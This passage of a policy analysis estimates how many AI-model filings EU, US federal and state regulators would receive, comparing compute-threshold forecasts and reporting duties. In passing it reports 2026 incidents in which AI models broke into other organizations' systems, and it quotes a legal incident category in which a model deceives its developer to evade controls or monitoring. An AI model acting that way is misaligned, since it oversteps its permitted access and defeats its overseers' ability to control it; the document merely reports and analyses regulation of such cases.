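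The hours per model will also vary between developers. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments they can follow to show they comply with the Act. The Commission mostly checks whether signatories keep to the code. Other developers have to explain their methods to the Office separately and may receive more requests for information and access. According to Christoph, Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed.

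Models that anyone can download also make the stock harder to estimate. The Commission's definition of a model's lifecycle includes its use, and people can keep using a downloaded model long after its developer has stopped offering it. If the Office takes the definition literally, such a model might never leave its list.

### Models that never reach the market

The Hugging Face incident raised the question of whether the Act applies to a model that its developer only tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and a company becomes responsible for a model by placing it on the EU market. Huxiu argues that the model in the incident may have been outside the rules at the time because it was for internal research and OpenAI never meant to release it. Huxiu also argues that lawmakers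 wrote the Act for finished products and did not foresee that an unfinished model could break into another company's systems.

Other lawyers think the exclusion is narrower. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume their in-house models are out of scope. The Commission's guidelines give this view some support, because they treat a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that runs part of a company's customer service would probably count as placed on the market.

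Research use is harder to classify. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), by Apollo Research, an organization that studies dangerous behavior in AI models, describes automating AI research as one of the most consequential and potentially concerning uses of internal models. A developer could say that this is research and therefore excluded. The Commission could answer that a company whose models write much of the code for its next product can't provide that product without them. The guidelines do not settle this, and they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

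The Commission's way of counting model families might bring some internal models within the rules. If a developer has released one version from a pre-training run, an unreleased version from the same run is legally the same model, so the duties already apply to it. This argument would not apply to a model from a new run with no released versions.

The notification deadline is weaker evidence than it seems that the Act covers internal use. A developer must file before training ends, so the Act reaches some models well before release, but the developer has to file early because it plans to put the model on the market. A developer that says it has no such plan can argue that it need not file until the plan changes, and by then it may have used the model internally for months.

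If the Commission or the Court decided that the rule covers unreleased models, developers would also have to file for each separate training run above 10^25 FLOP whose model they have not released. Forecasts based on public releases omit these runs, and only the developers know how many there are.

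## American AI reporting rules: few companies, repeated reports

American reporting rules for AI developers start at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, so they reach fewer companies. Under state laws now in force or about to start, covered companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue generally have to report every few months, even if they haven't trained a new model. Most filings are therefore these regular reports.

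### The federal rule that never took effect

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful general-purpose models. The order set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. At half its peak speed, such a cluster could train a model with 10^26 operations in about 23 days.

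The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency best known for export controls, surveyed AI developers in January 2024. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have replaced that single survey with quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule.

Under the proposal, a company would have emailed BIS in any quarter when it was training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. BIS would have responded with questions about the company's training plans, its security, who held the model's parameters, and the results of its red-team tests (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to supply anything missing and seven to clarify an answer. Because every notification would have led to these questions,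 the escalation rate would have been 100%.

A single training run could have produced 11 emails. A company that planned a run from September through December, and trained nothing else above the threshold, would have reported it as a plan in April and July, as work in progress in October, and as activity from the previous quarter in January. It would then have had to confirm, for each of the next seven quarters, that it had nothing to report.

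### The 5,000-hour estimate

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that the survey would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies shared those hours equally, each would spend 333 hours a year, or 83 per quarterly report. The FTC estimated 37 hours for its old merger form and 105 for its new one. If only five companies shared the 5,000 hours, each would spend 250 hours per quarterly report.

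The proposal does not explain how BIS arrived at 5,000 hours, and the figure does not cover the whole rule. It applies to "new respondents", which may exclude companies that had already answered the January survey, and it leaves out biological models because BIS planned a separate survey for them. BIS did not estimate its own staff's time, although the rule would have committed them to writing questions for every company and checking the answers.

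The range of zero to 15 companies was also an estimate for one point in time. BIS noted that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. If training compute quadruples every year, a developer whose largest run is half the threshold will cross it in about six months. BIS expected the number of companies to grow, but thought that future changes to the threshold, which the Commerce Department had not yet decided, might limit the growth.

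The proposal would have counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step of most AI training, as two operations. A developer that counted it as one would report half as much compute, so a run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations would appear to fall below the threshold.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, objected to the quarterly schedule, arguing that it would burden BIS as well as companies because officials would have to review large amounts of information quickly (CCIA, 2024). It proposed reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. With 15 companies, a quarterly schedule produces 60 notifications a year and a yearly one produces 15. Review time would fall by less, because each report would cover a longer period. With yearly reports, BIS also might not learn of a training run until it was over, unless companies had to report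 their plans a full year ahead.

### The state laws in December 2026

California passed the first of three similar state laws, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act reached its final form on March 27, 2026, and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with the first state law to require yearly outside audits of these developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Some of its duties start in January 2027 and others a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

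All three laws cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | Publish, review yearly | Publish, review yearly | Same, from 2028 |
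| Report on each new or substantially modified model (all frontier developers) | Publish by release | Publish by release | Publish by release |
| Summary of risks from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or a schedule the agency accepts |
| Critical safety incident (all frontier developers) | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
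| Company disclosure statement (large developers) | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit (large developers) | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Receiving body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General also gets incident reports and audits |

All three states require a report within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police, when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

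The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the laws define as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Companies publish both their frameworks and their release reports on their own websites. The state offices receive only the internal-use summaries, incident reports, disclosure statements and audits.

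Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. That is fair for the definitions, since the same companies qualify under each law. A company can also publish one framework for all three, but it has to send its risk summaries to three separate offices, so the common standard does not reduce the paperwork the states receive.

The laws probably exclude most companies that adapt someone else's model. California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute that the company itself has used or intends to use. Illinois leaves out that wording, and its definition of a frontier model includes the compute of the original run. Under the Illinois law, a company that fine-tuned another developer's 10^26 FLOP model might have to argue that it did not train a frontier model. The EU's test for modified models, a third of the original compute, would cover more companies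 than the California and New York wording.

In California and New York, a company that "has trained" a frontier model remains a frontier developer even if it stops training new ones, so the number of covered companies can grow while few developers train new models. A start-up that crosses 10^26 FLOP with little revenue must file only release and incident reports, but once its yearly revenue passes $500 million, it must also send risk summaries from the following year.

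California's threshold will stay at 10^26 unless lawmakers change it. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law instead has the state's technology department recommend changes every year, starting in 2027. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had advised the state to include ways to adapt thresholds over time, including by replacing the measure itself.

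### Disclosure statements and audits

The New York and Illinois disclosure statements resemble company registrations more than reports on a model. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The company must file again after any material change, so a start-up that sells a large stake to a new investor or replaces one of its contacts may have to file well before the two years are up.

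Both states prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without a current statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer, though the Attorney General can also sue for up to $1 million for a first violation.

The statements should produce the first official count of covered companies, because both states must publish a list of the large developers that have filed. Both states also charge those developers for the cost of running the law. If a program cost $2 million a year and developers split it equally, each would pay $200,000 if there were ten of them and $500,000 if there were four.

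Audits move much of the review work out of the government. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor has access to unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. The company pays the auditor but may not tie the payment to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The state then receives a redacted report, so its officials depend on the auditor's judgment about material they may never see.

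### Counting by company, by model and by event

The number of risk summaries and disclosure statements depends on how many companies there are, the number of release reports on how many models there are, and the number of incident reports on how many incidents occur. A forecast that counts only models above the threshold will miss most of the filings the states receive.

This estimate assumes ten large developers that each release four new or substantially modified frontier models a year and together have five reportable incidents a year. The incident rate is a rough guess based on incidents that became public in 2026. Mission Local describes a breach that OpenAI disclosed, several more in which models at Anthropic and Meta gained access to outside organizations' systems, and a May incident that Reuters tied to OpenAI. That makes at least four incidents at three companies within the year.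 The numbers below are illustrative, and 2028 is the first year in which all the duties apply.

| Document | Depends on | California, 2026 | Three states, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use risk summaries | Companies | 40 | 120 |
| Disclosure statements | Companies | 0 | 15 |
| Audit reports | Companies | 0 | 10 |
| Incident reports | Events | 5 | 15 |
| **Total sent to state offices** | | **45** | **160** |
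| Release reports (published only) | Models | 40 | 40 |

In both columns, company-based reports make up about nine in ten of the documents sent to the states. The table counts an incident report once per state, although Illinois requires it to go to two offices. In the earlier EU example, ten developers, each with two large training runs, filed a total of 20 notifications a year. The same developers would send American states eight times as many documents, most of them about models already reported to the states.

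The totals respond very differently to growth:

| Change in the California example | Sent to the state | Release reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 40 |
| Twice as many companies | 90 | 80 |
| Twice as many releases per company | 45 | 80 |
| Twice as many incidents per company | 50 | 40 |
| Yearly risk summaries instead of quarterly | 15 | 40 |

The last row is a real possibility, because California lets a developer choose its own reasonable schedule as long as it tells the state in writing. The law also requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, so a company that did no assessment in a given quarter could argue that it had nothing to send. Forty summaries a year is therefore closer to a maximum than a forecast for California. New York and Illinois have more control over the number, because their offices must agree to any other schedule.

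A count of documents overstates how much of the work comes from summaries, because an incident takes much longer to handle. If an official needed 10 hours to read a summary and 200 to deal with an incident, California's 40 summaries would take 400 hours and its five incidents 1,000. Incidents would take more time in total as long as each one took more than eight times as long as a summary. If the Attorney General's staff also spent 20 hours checking each release report for false or misleading statements, that would add 800 hours, or twice that if companies released twice as many models.

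The law gives priority to incidents too. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every incident report from a developer, but does not require it to review the risk summaries.

### How many incidents would count

None of the 2026 incidents necessarily required a report under these laws. The three states use the same four categories of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
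- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A model that breaks into another company's computers doesn't fit any of the first three categories unless the break-in leads to injury, death or very large losses. It could fit the fourth if the model had deceived its developer to get out. The fourth category's exception covers only tests designed to provoke deception, so a model that deceived its developer during a test of its hacking skills might still require a report. Late amendments to the California bill narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the Privacy and Consumer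 Protection Committee. This must have reduced the expected number of reports.

The number of reports under the strict definition could easily be zero in most years. Companies may still report more than they have to, because penalties apply only to missing reports and, since reports are confidential, an unnecessary one does them little harm. British buyers face a similar choice under investment screening and seem to file some deals that don't need it. A 72-hour deadline also encourages developers to report before they have all the facts. All three laws allow a developer to amend a report later, so one incident could lead to eight documents, an original and an amendment at each of the four offices in the three states.

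Members of the public can also report incidents, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* site accepts their reports through the same portal as the companies' reports. The number of public reports may be the hardest to predict because it depends more on publicity about AI than on the number of developers. One widely shared video could produce more reports than ten developers send in a year. The state may review public reports but doesn't have to, so it can control how much time they take.

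### Official counts and budgets

By early December 2026, California did not appear to have published a count of the reports it had received. The Office of Emergency Services must each year send the Legislature an anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on January 1, 2027. New York's first annual report is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that.

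Even these reports may not show the full workload. The California section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires aggregated information about critical safety incidents but not about the quarterly risk summaries. With so few developers, the state may also find it hard to give details without revealing which company an incident concerns. Outsiders have no other easy way to check, because they cannot obtain the incident reports through public records requests (CalMatters, 2025).

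California's budget estimate is just as hard to use. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, partly to set up reporting and review incident reports. But the earlier version of the bill sent those reports to the Attorney General, and the final law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services. The estimate therefore seems to describe work that the department no longer does. The analysis gives no figure for the office that now does it, and it doesn't give the number of companies or reports the eight staff would handle.

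### How a federal rule would change the count

All three states allow a federal rule to replace some state reporting, but this would reduce their workloads by different amounts. In California, a developer that follows a state-approved federal standard for incident reporting complies with the state's own incident rule, so the state might receive no incident reports from that developer. New York would still receive them, because developers using a federal standard must send its office a copy when they report to the federal government.

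Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole law only if the standard also required independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's. A federal law that covered only incident reporting would therefore leave all of Illinois's duties in place. It would also leave the quarterly summaries in California and New York, which account for half of the documents in the three-state example. To reduce filings substantially, a federal law would also have to replace the states' periodic reports.

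## Counting the models above a compute threshold

There is no published count of EU notifications, so a planner has to rely on forecasts of how many models developers will train above 10^25 FLOP. Two came out in spring 2025. Kumar and Manning estimated how much computing power the AI industry will have and divided it among models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from an estimate of what companies will spend on the largest training run.

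Both forecasts used Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts. Epoch counts a model as notable if it has more than 1,000 citations, cost more than $1 million to train, has more than a million monthly users, set a record on a recognized benchmark, or is clearly important historically.

### Dividing up a compute budget

Kumar and Manning work in five steps:

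1. They project the compute available for all AI work. Training compute in the database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean expected 3.4-fold growth in total AI compute. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight, a choice they call subjective, which produces growth of about 4.1-fold a year.
2. They assume that 40% of this compute trains released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Experiments and running models for users take the rest.
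3. They draw the size of the largest run at random, between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute.
4. They divide the training compute among model sizes, using a pattern that held from 2017 to 2023. If *m* is a model's size as a fraction of the largest run, all models of that size or smaller together receive a share *m^k* of the compute, with *k* between 0.9 and 1.1.
5. They draw models at random in each size band until that band's compute runs out, and repeat the whole simulation 1,000 times.

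With *k* = 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest run receive 90% of the training compute. The next factor of ten down receives 9%, but its models are also ten times smaller, so each band contains about the same number of models. If the largest run takes 20% of the year's training compute, a typical model in the top band takes about 6.3%, and 90% of the compute pays for about 14 models. This gives a rule of thumb that a regulator can apply without a simulation:

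> new models a year ≈ models per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude between the threshold and the largest run

If the largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it is 1.7 orders of magnitude above the EU threshold, which implies about 24 new models a year. If the largest run grows fourfold every year, the gap widens by 0.6 orders of magnitude annually, and the number of new models a year rises by about eight each year. If the largest run stops growing, the number of new models a year levels off.

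The number of models per order of magnitude of compute depends heavily on how concentrated the compute is. In Kumar and Manning's example, each order of magnitude contains about 56 models if the largest run uses 5% of the total compute, and about five if it uses 50%.

Their forecasts of how many models developers will have released by the end of each year are below, with the range that contains 90% of the simulations in brackets:

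| Threshold (FLOP) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10^28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (0–8) |

The ranges cover uncertainty about growth and concentration, but not about every assumption. Kumar and Manning reran the forecast with other choices, which moved the 2028 median for 10^25 FLOP a long way:

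| Assumption changed | Median for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 165 |
| Every share from 5% to 50% equally likely for the largest run | 137 |
| 6.3-fold growth gets 10% of the weight instead of 25% | 150 |
| 6.3-fold growth gets 50% of the weight | 195 |
| Training takes 70–90% of compute | 221 |
| Small models get much more of the compute (*k* between 0.5 and 0.7) | 359 |

The paper gives the same figures for a milder shift toward small models as for the higher training share, so one of the two sets must be a copying error. The last row matters most because the database misses many small models, and by 2028 a 10^25 FLOP model will be small compared with the largest ones. Kumar and Manning suggest a lower *k* as one way to correct for the missing models.

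### New models each year

Subtracting one year's total from the next gives an estimate of the flow:

| New models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, median | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP, low to high | 14–37 | 19–55 | 25–82 | 27–105 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, median | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |

These figures are approximate. The difference between two medians can differ from the median of the differences, because the simulation with the median count in 2027 may not have the median count in 2028. The low and high figures, found by subtracting the ends of the ranges, are approximate for the same reason. The medians still rise by eight to ten models a year at the EU threshold, consistent with the rule of thumb.

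### Epoch's forecast from spending

Epoch AI first estimates the size of the largest training run from the cost of the computing cluster, its performance per dollar, and the length of the run. In its median scenario, the cost triples every year from about $3 billion at the start of 2025, performance per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, and runs lengthen by about 13% a year from 100 days. The largest run then grows about 4.6-fold a year, in line with the historical trend.

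Epoch next projects how many notable models developers release each year and how many of those use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It draws that many models from the historical spread of model sizes and counts the ones above each threshold. Two other scenarios change the spending and the two model counts:

| Scenario | Largest cluster, 2030 | Notable models in 2030 | Of which near the largest | Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
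|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

Epoch originally assumed $300 billion for the median scenario and $2 trillion for the aggressive one. It reduced both figures after calculating that training all the forecast models would take too much electricity. Even the reduced aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts, roughly the highest estimate of total AI power demand for 2030 that Epoch found.

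The two forecasts start out close to each other at 10^26 FLOP and then separate. Epoch gives its totals by the start of a year, so the table treats them as totals for the end of the year before:

| Models above 10^26 FLOP, end of year | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | about 10 |
| 2026 | 24 | about 30 |
| 2027 | 47 | about 80 |
| 2028 | 81 | |
| 2029 | | over 200 |

Epoch's totals imply about 20 new models in 2026 and 50 in 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 17 and 23. Part of the 2027 gap probably arises because Kumar and Manning assume that training's share of compute drops from 40% to 30% that year, while Epoch's method includes no such drop.

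### How the methods did on past years

Kumar and Manning ran their model for 2020 to 2023 and compared it with the number of models in the database. The table gives the actual count, with the model's 90% range in brackets:

| Threshold (FLOP) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 2 (0–4) | 9 (8–27) | 29 (19–60) | 54 (36–128) |
| 10^24 | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–3) | 8 (3–10) | 19 (13–44) |
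| 10^25 | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 4 (0–5) |

Every count is inside its range, which the paper calls considerable evidence for the forecast. The evidence is weaker than that because the paper fitted its model to data from 2017 to 2023, which include the four years it tested. Also, four of the 12 comparisons are zeros that any reasonable method would get right, and a range of 36 to 128 is so wide that a count is unlikely to fall outside it.

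Epoch's test is stricter because it withheld data. Using data only up to 2022, its prediction of the number of new models in 2024 was off by an average of five models across the four highest thresholds. Using data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. But Epoch extrapolated the compute trend directly for this test, so the test doesn't check the steps that start from spending.

The best evidence of the forecasts' accuracy comes from model counts made after their data ended. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to match Epoch's database. By mid-2025 Epoch's count had risen by nine to 33. At that pace it would have reached about 42 by December, near the forecast of 45.

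### Thresholds tied to the largest run

A frontier-connected threshold, which moves with the largest run, produces a steadier number of filings. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator resets it every three months. They forecast the number of new models caught each year from 2025 to 2028:

| Distance from the largest model | Median per year | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude (about threefold) | 6–8 | 3–17 |
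| One order of magnitude (tenfold) | 14–16 | 7–35 |
| One and a half (about thirtyfold) | 20–24 | 11–55 |

The median counts stay flat because the number of models in a band depends on how concentrated compute is, not on the total amount. In 2028, a tenfold band would catch about 15 new models, compared with 48 with a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The count would still vary a lot from year to year. The database contains 7 models within a tenfold band in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Kumar and Manning's median for 2021 was only 9. A regulator with staff for 15 filings a year would have had about twice the staff it needed in 2020 and too few in 2021.

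One large run can also move the threshold abruptly. Epoch AI estimates that the largest model before 2025 used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, which would have raised the threshold about ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the same month at about 3.4 × 10^25, would have needed a filing under the old threshold but not under the new one. Updating the threshold only every three months would delay such a jump but not make it smaller.

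### How solid the count of 33 is

Epoch names 33 models and explains its compute estimate for each. It rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. The speculative estimates include those for all three video models. Six models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a small error could take them off the list.

When a developer published too little information to calculate a model's compute, Epoch often inferred it from the model's benchmark scores. In tests on models whose compute Epoch knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, but Alibaba trained it with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it.

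The list may also contain more models than the EU would count. Epoch lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately, although it thinks they probably build on an earlier model about as capable as GPT-4o. Under the Commission's rule for counting model families, o1 and o3 might not need their own filings.

Secondhand counts are even less reliable. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) reported that the number of models above the EU threshold had risen from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks. Epoch had already counted about 30 in April 2025, so the jump must reflect a different source or definition. An authority that uses outside counts should work directly from Epoch's list and record the date and counting rule.

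### The missing models

When Epoch AI published its forecast in May 2025, it knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and 84 of those had a compute estimate. A forecast extrapolated from those 84 can therefore be too low by a factor of about four for thresholds far below the largest run.

If training runs keep growing at recent rates, by 2028 the largest would exceed 10^25 FLOP by about the same factor as the largest in 2025 exceeded 10^23. The undercount at 10^25 should still be smaller than it was at 10^23, because any model that costs more than $1 million to train counts as notable. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so such models should stay above that limit for several years. A run of 10^23 FLOP costs about a hundredth as much. Missing compute estimates are the more serious problem,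 because developers have become more secretive.

By 2026 there was too little public data to check the forecasts. The model table that Epoch AI publishes with its capability index, a combined score across many benchmarks, runs through June 2026 and has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Estimates above 10^25 FLOP exist for three models from the second half of 2025: Grok 4 (5 × 10^26), GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25) and Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10^25). In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run. Leading runs had been growing about fivefold a year, so either developers slowed down or, more likely, they stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate the compute of their largest runs.

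Public release dates allow a rough check on the median forecast of 32 new models in 2026, which works out to about 13 in five months. From February through June 2026, the table lists 12 releases by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, not counting the Pro, mini and nano versions. The forecast, however, covers developers in every country. The releases would match the forecast only if nearly all of them came from separate large training runs, or if other companies made up the difference. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 within four months, and outsiders do not know whether these share a pre-training run.

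### Whether compute is growing as forecast

Chip data support growth of about fourfold a year for the leading developers, at least through 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. By the end of 2025, the five leading developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million NVIDIA H100 chips. The smallest of the five, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had the equivalent of 615,000. Running all of them at half their peak speed, it could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four days.

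The world's supply of AI chips grows more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimated the world total at about 20 million H100 equivalents in 2026. Leading developers have grown faster than the total by taking a larger share of it. If both rates continued, the five leading developers would be using every AI chip in the world by about the middle of 2028, so fourfold growth can't last much longer than that. Training runs are also approaching a practical limit on length. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach about nine months around 2027, after which developers would need more chips to keep up the pace.

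By the rule of thumb, the number of new models above 10^25 FLOP would rise by about four a year even if growth in the largest training run slowed to a doubling each year.

Kumar and Manning's 40% training share looks far too high if read literally. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The figure was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. OpenAI also uses about half of its compute to serve users, so its final runs may take only about 5% of the total. The high share probably matters little, because it mainly sets the forecast's starting level, which matched the count for 2024. A shift in the share over time would change the forecast, but there is too little data to measure one.

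### Reinforcement learning and the faster gains of 2026

Since late 2024, developers have improved models largely by adding reinforcement learning after pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how this at first reduced the compute used in training runs. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. The new methods let them get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, so OpenAI could make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

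The same trend can also push smaller models over a threshold. Epoch cites an estimate that developers can increase the compute used in this later stage tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would equal pre-training after eight months. A model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would then total 1.2 × 10^25 and need a filing in the EU. The effect is probably temporary. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, calculated that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more compute when it answers. He expects further large increases to become impractical soon. Compute that a model uses to answer questions doesn't count toward any of the training thresholds.

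Models also improved faster in 2026, although the largest known training run had not grown. The record score on Epoch AI's capability index rose by about 0.9 points a month from March 2023 to December 2025, and by about 1.2 points a month from then until June 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, scored 149.7, close to the 150.0 that GPT-5 scored in August 2025 with about seven times the estimated compute.

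Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the EU threshold, but the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Forecasters cannot tell whether a model like this needs a filing. If many developers train close to the threshold, a large share of the filings will depend on small differences in how they count compute.

### From models to filings

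The forecasts count models released anywhere in the world, but an authority receives filings only for the models its law covers. The calculation below estimates EU filings from Kumar and Manning's 2027 figures for the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The adjustments to those figures are assumptions.

| EU filings, 2027 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models in the forecast | 25 | 40 | 82 |
| Models the forecast misses | 0 | +8 | +27 |
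| Not offered in the EU | −8 | −7 | −5 |
| Same training run as another release | −3 | −4 | 0 |
| Modified by a second company | 0 | +2 | +10 |
| Never released | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| **Filings** | **14** | **39** | **124** |

The adjustment for missing models is based on the 22 models that Epoch could not confidently rule out. If about a third of them were above the threshold, the true count would be about 20% higher than 33, and if half were, it would be a third higher. The middle case assumes that 15% of the models are not offered in the EU, because five of the 33 came from Chinese or Saudi developers. The low case assumes 30% and the high case 5%. A Chinese model that anyone can download may still count as offered in the EU, which would favor the high case.

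The low case removes 20% of the remaining models, and the middle case 10%, to account for releases that share a training run. The Commission expects few companies to modify a model enough to become responsible for it, so the middle case includes only two such companies. The high case assumes that the EU rule covers unreleased models and that ten developers each train one a year.

The same steps give about 11, 31 and 90 filings for 2026 in the low, middle and high cases, and 15, 46 and 153 for 2028. In the middle case the adjustments nearly cancel, so Kumar and Manning's medians are a reasonable first estimate of EU filings. The high case combines several unfavorable assumptions, so the real number should rarely exceed it. Even so, the high case for 2027 is nine times the low case, whereas in the merger records the busiest of ten years had only about twice as many filings as the quietest.

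Filings will also come before releases, because developers must notify the Commission of planned runs. If they come half a year earlier on average, the 2027 starting figure should be halfway between the forecasts for 2027 and 2028, or 44 instead of 40.

The number of companies filing should grow more slowly than the number of filings. Twelve developers trained the 33 models on Epoch's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of those models. According to *AI Act Documents*, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice was based on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, while the number of models above the threshold could reach the hundreds within a few years. If ten developers file in 2027, the middle case works out to about four filings each.

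The Commission could also reduce the count by raising the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would lower Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2027 from 40 new models to 23. Epoch's totals imply about 50 new models above 10^26 that year, which is more than Kumar and Manning expect above the current threshold.

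## Counting the models above a capability threshold

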